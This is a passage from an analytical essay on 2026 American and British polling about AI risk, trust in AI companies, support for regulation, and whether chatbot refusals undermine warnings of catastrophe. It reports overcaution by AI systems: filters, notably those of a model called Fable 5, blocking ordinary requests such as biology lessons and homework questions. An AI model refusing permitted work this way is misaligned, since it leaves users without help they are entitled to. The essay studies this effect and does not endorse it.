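Age is no better as a substitute. Adults under 30 were less likely than those 65 and over to be very concerned about AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons in Verasight's June survey, and YouGov's spring poll found a similar gap on harmful weapons in general (37% versus 51%). But the two age groups hardly differed on the end of the human race (43% and 44%), and only 8% of the younger group were "not at all concerned" about it, compared with 17% of the older one. If refusals had led young people to dismiss warnings of catastrophe, more of them should have chosen that answer.

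### Why people distrust AI companies

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all. In the Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

This distrust evidently doesn't stop people from believing that AI is dangerous. If 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders and 73% are concerned about human survival, at least 47% hold both views. They may even distrust AI leaders partly because they think AI is dangerous. Many of them presumably also suspect AI companies of exaggerating for profit, but they are still worried.

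When people explain their distrust in their own words, they talk about how companies behave. In the United States, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask open-ended questions about AI, and 32% of respondents raised corporate responsibility and trust. This theme included profit motives, transparency, and the need for companies to explain what their systems can and can't do. In the British version, 32% raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, which filters are meant to prevent.

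Over-restriction hardly appears in the standard polls, partly because pollsters don't offer it as an answer. YouGov's spring survey listed 15 possible bad results of AI, from deepfakes to the loss of face-to-face contact, but did not include chatbots refusing reasonable requests. The polls therefore show that pollsters have not treated refusals as a major public concern, but they can't show whether few people mind them.

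Polls also provide little evidence about why some people doubt the warnings. YouGov's survey suggests one reason, since 27% thought AI was unlikely ever to become more intelligent than people, and another 19% weren't sure. People who think AI will never be that capable can dismiss a warning about superintelligence whatever they think of safety researchers.

Refusals could contribute to this kind of doubt without making anyone distrust safety work. Users who see a chatbot confuse a biology lesson with a weapons program may conclude that AI isn't capable enough to threaten humanity. That conclusion would be mistaken, because the classifier made the error, not the model, but most users can't know that. A survey could test for this effect by asking people who have had requests refused how capable they think AI is.

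### Support for guardrails

A large majority of Americans want more control over AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it was important for the country to establish AI guardrails, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, at least 60% must both distrust those leaders and support the standards, or about four in five of those who distrust them. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less.

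In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were the least likely to think the government regulates AI too much (6%, compared with 13% of people who had not used AI). If needless refusals were turning users against safety measures in general, heavy users would probably be more likely to think this. But rules for companies are different from limits on one's own requests. A person may well want a strict law against helping terrorists and still be angry when a filter blocks a homework question.

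Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March, a few months before the launch of Fable 5. The share who thought the government regulates AI too much was 8% in both rounds. Few of them are likely to have encountered Fable 5's filters, so this is a weak test of how refusals affect users. But it suggests that the ridicule of those filters in June did not turn the wider public against regulation.

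Companies may lose more trust when their safeguards let too much through than when they block too much. YouGov asked who should be legally responsible when someone uses an AI system to create content that encourages people to harm themselves. Only 19% would hold just the user responsible, while 23% named the company that created the system and 51% named both, so 74% would hold the company at least partly responsible. For libelous content, 67% would. In the Annenberg survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online, and 11% expected a positive one.

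A company that loosened its filters to win back annoyed users could therefore lose the trust of a larger group if the chatbot then helped someone hurt themselves. These surveys don't measure how much each kind of failure reduces trust, and the effect probably depends on the subject. A parent who wants a chatbot to refuse questions about methods of suicide has no reason to want it to refuse questions about protein. A filter can be too strict about biology and too lax about self-harm, and a company can fix one fault without accepting the other.

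### What happens when people hear a warning

Experiments can show whether people still respond to a new warning, which surveys of existing opinion can't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

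Warnings can still raise concern, at least for as long as an experiment lasts. If the public had already learned to ignore talk of AI catastrophe, the headlines should have had no effect. But refusals could have weakened the effect without eliminating it, and the experiments could not test this because they did not vary whether people had encountered refusals.

The warnings of September 2026 were a less controlled test. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week when several people had publicly warned about AI, and the American polls from that month found high levels of concern. About three months earlier, Fable 5's filters had become a joke online. The refusals did not prevent a large part of the public from saying it was worried, though even more people might have said so without them.

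### Worry that isn't a priority

Many people who say they fear an AI catastrophe give it little thought. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high.

By subtraction, about 2% of all voters both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That means roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of other voters. These figures are small enough that rounding could change the comparison, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

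This gap matters because refusals might make people less willing to act on a warning without changing how much concern they report in polls. Voters' low ranking of AI would fit that, but it has simpler explanations. People have to weigh AI against problems they face every week, such as the cost of living. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. The poll also ended six days before Fable 5 came out, so that model's refusals can't have caused the low ranking.

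Respondents to YouGov's spring survey were also more concerned about nearer dangers. Of those surveyed, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs, but only 18% about AI ending the human race.

Opinion can move quickly when the effects are local, and people can oppose a nearby data center without believing in an AI catastrophe. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people who opposed building new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not change significantly.

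Polls find broad support for action on AI. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result shows how many people would change their vote, pay higher prices or give up a useful chatbot in order to slow or stop development.
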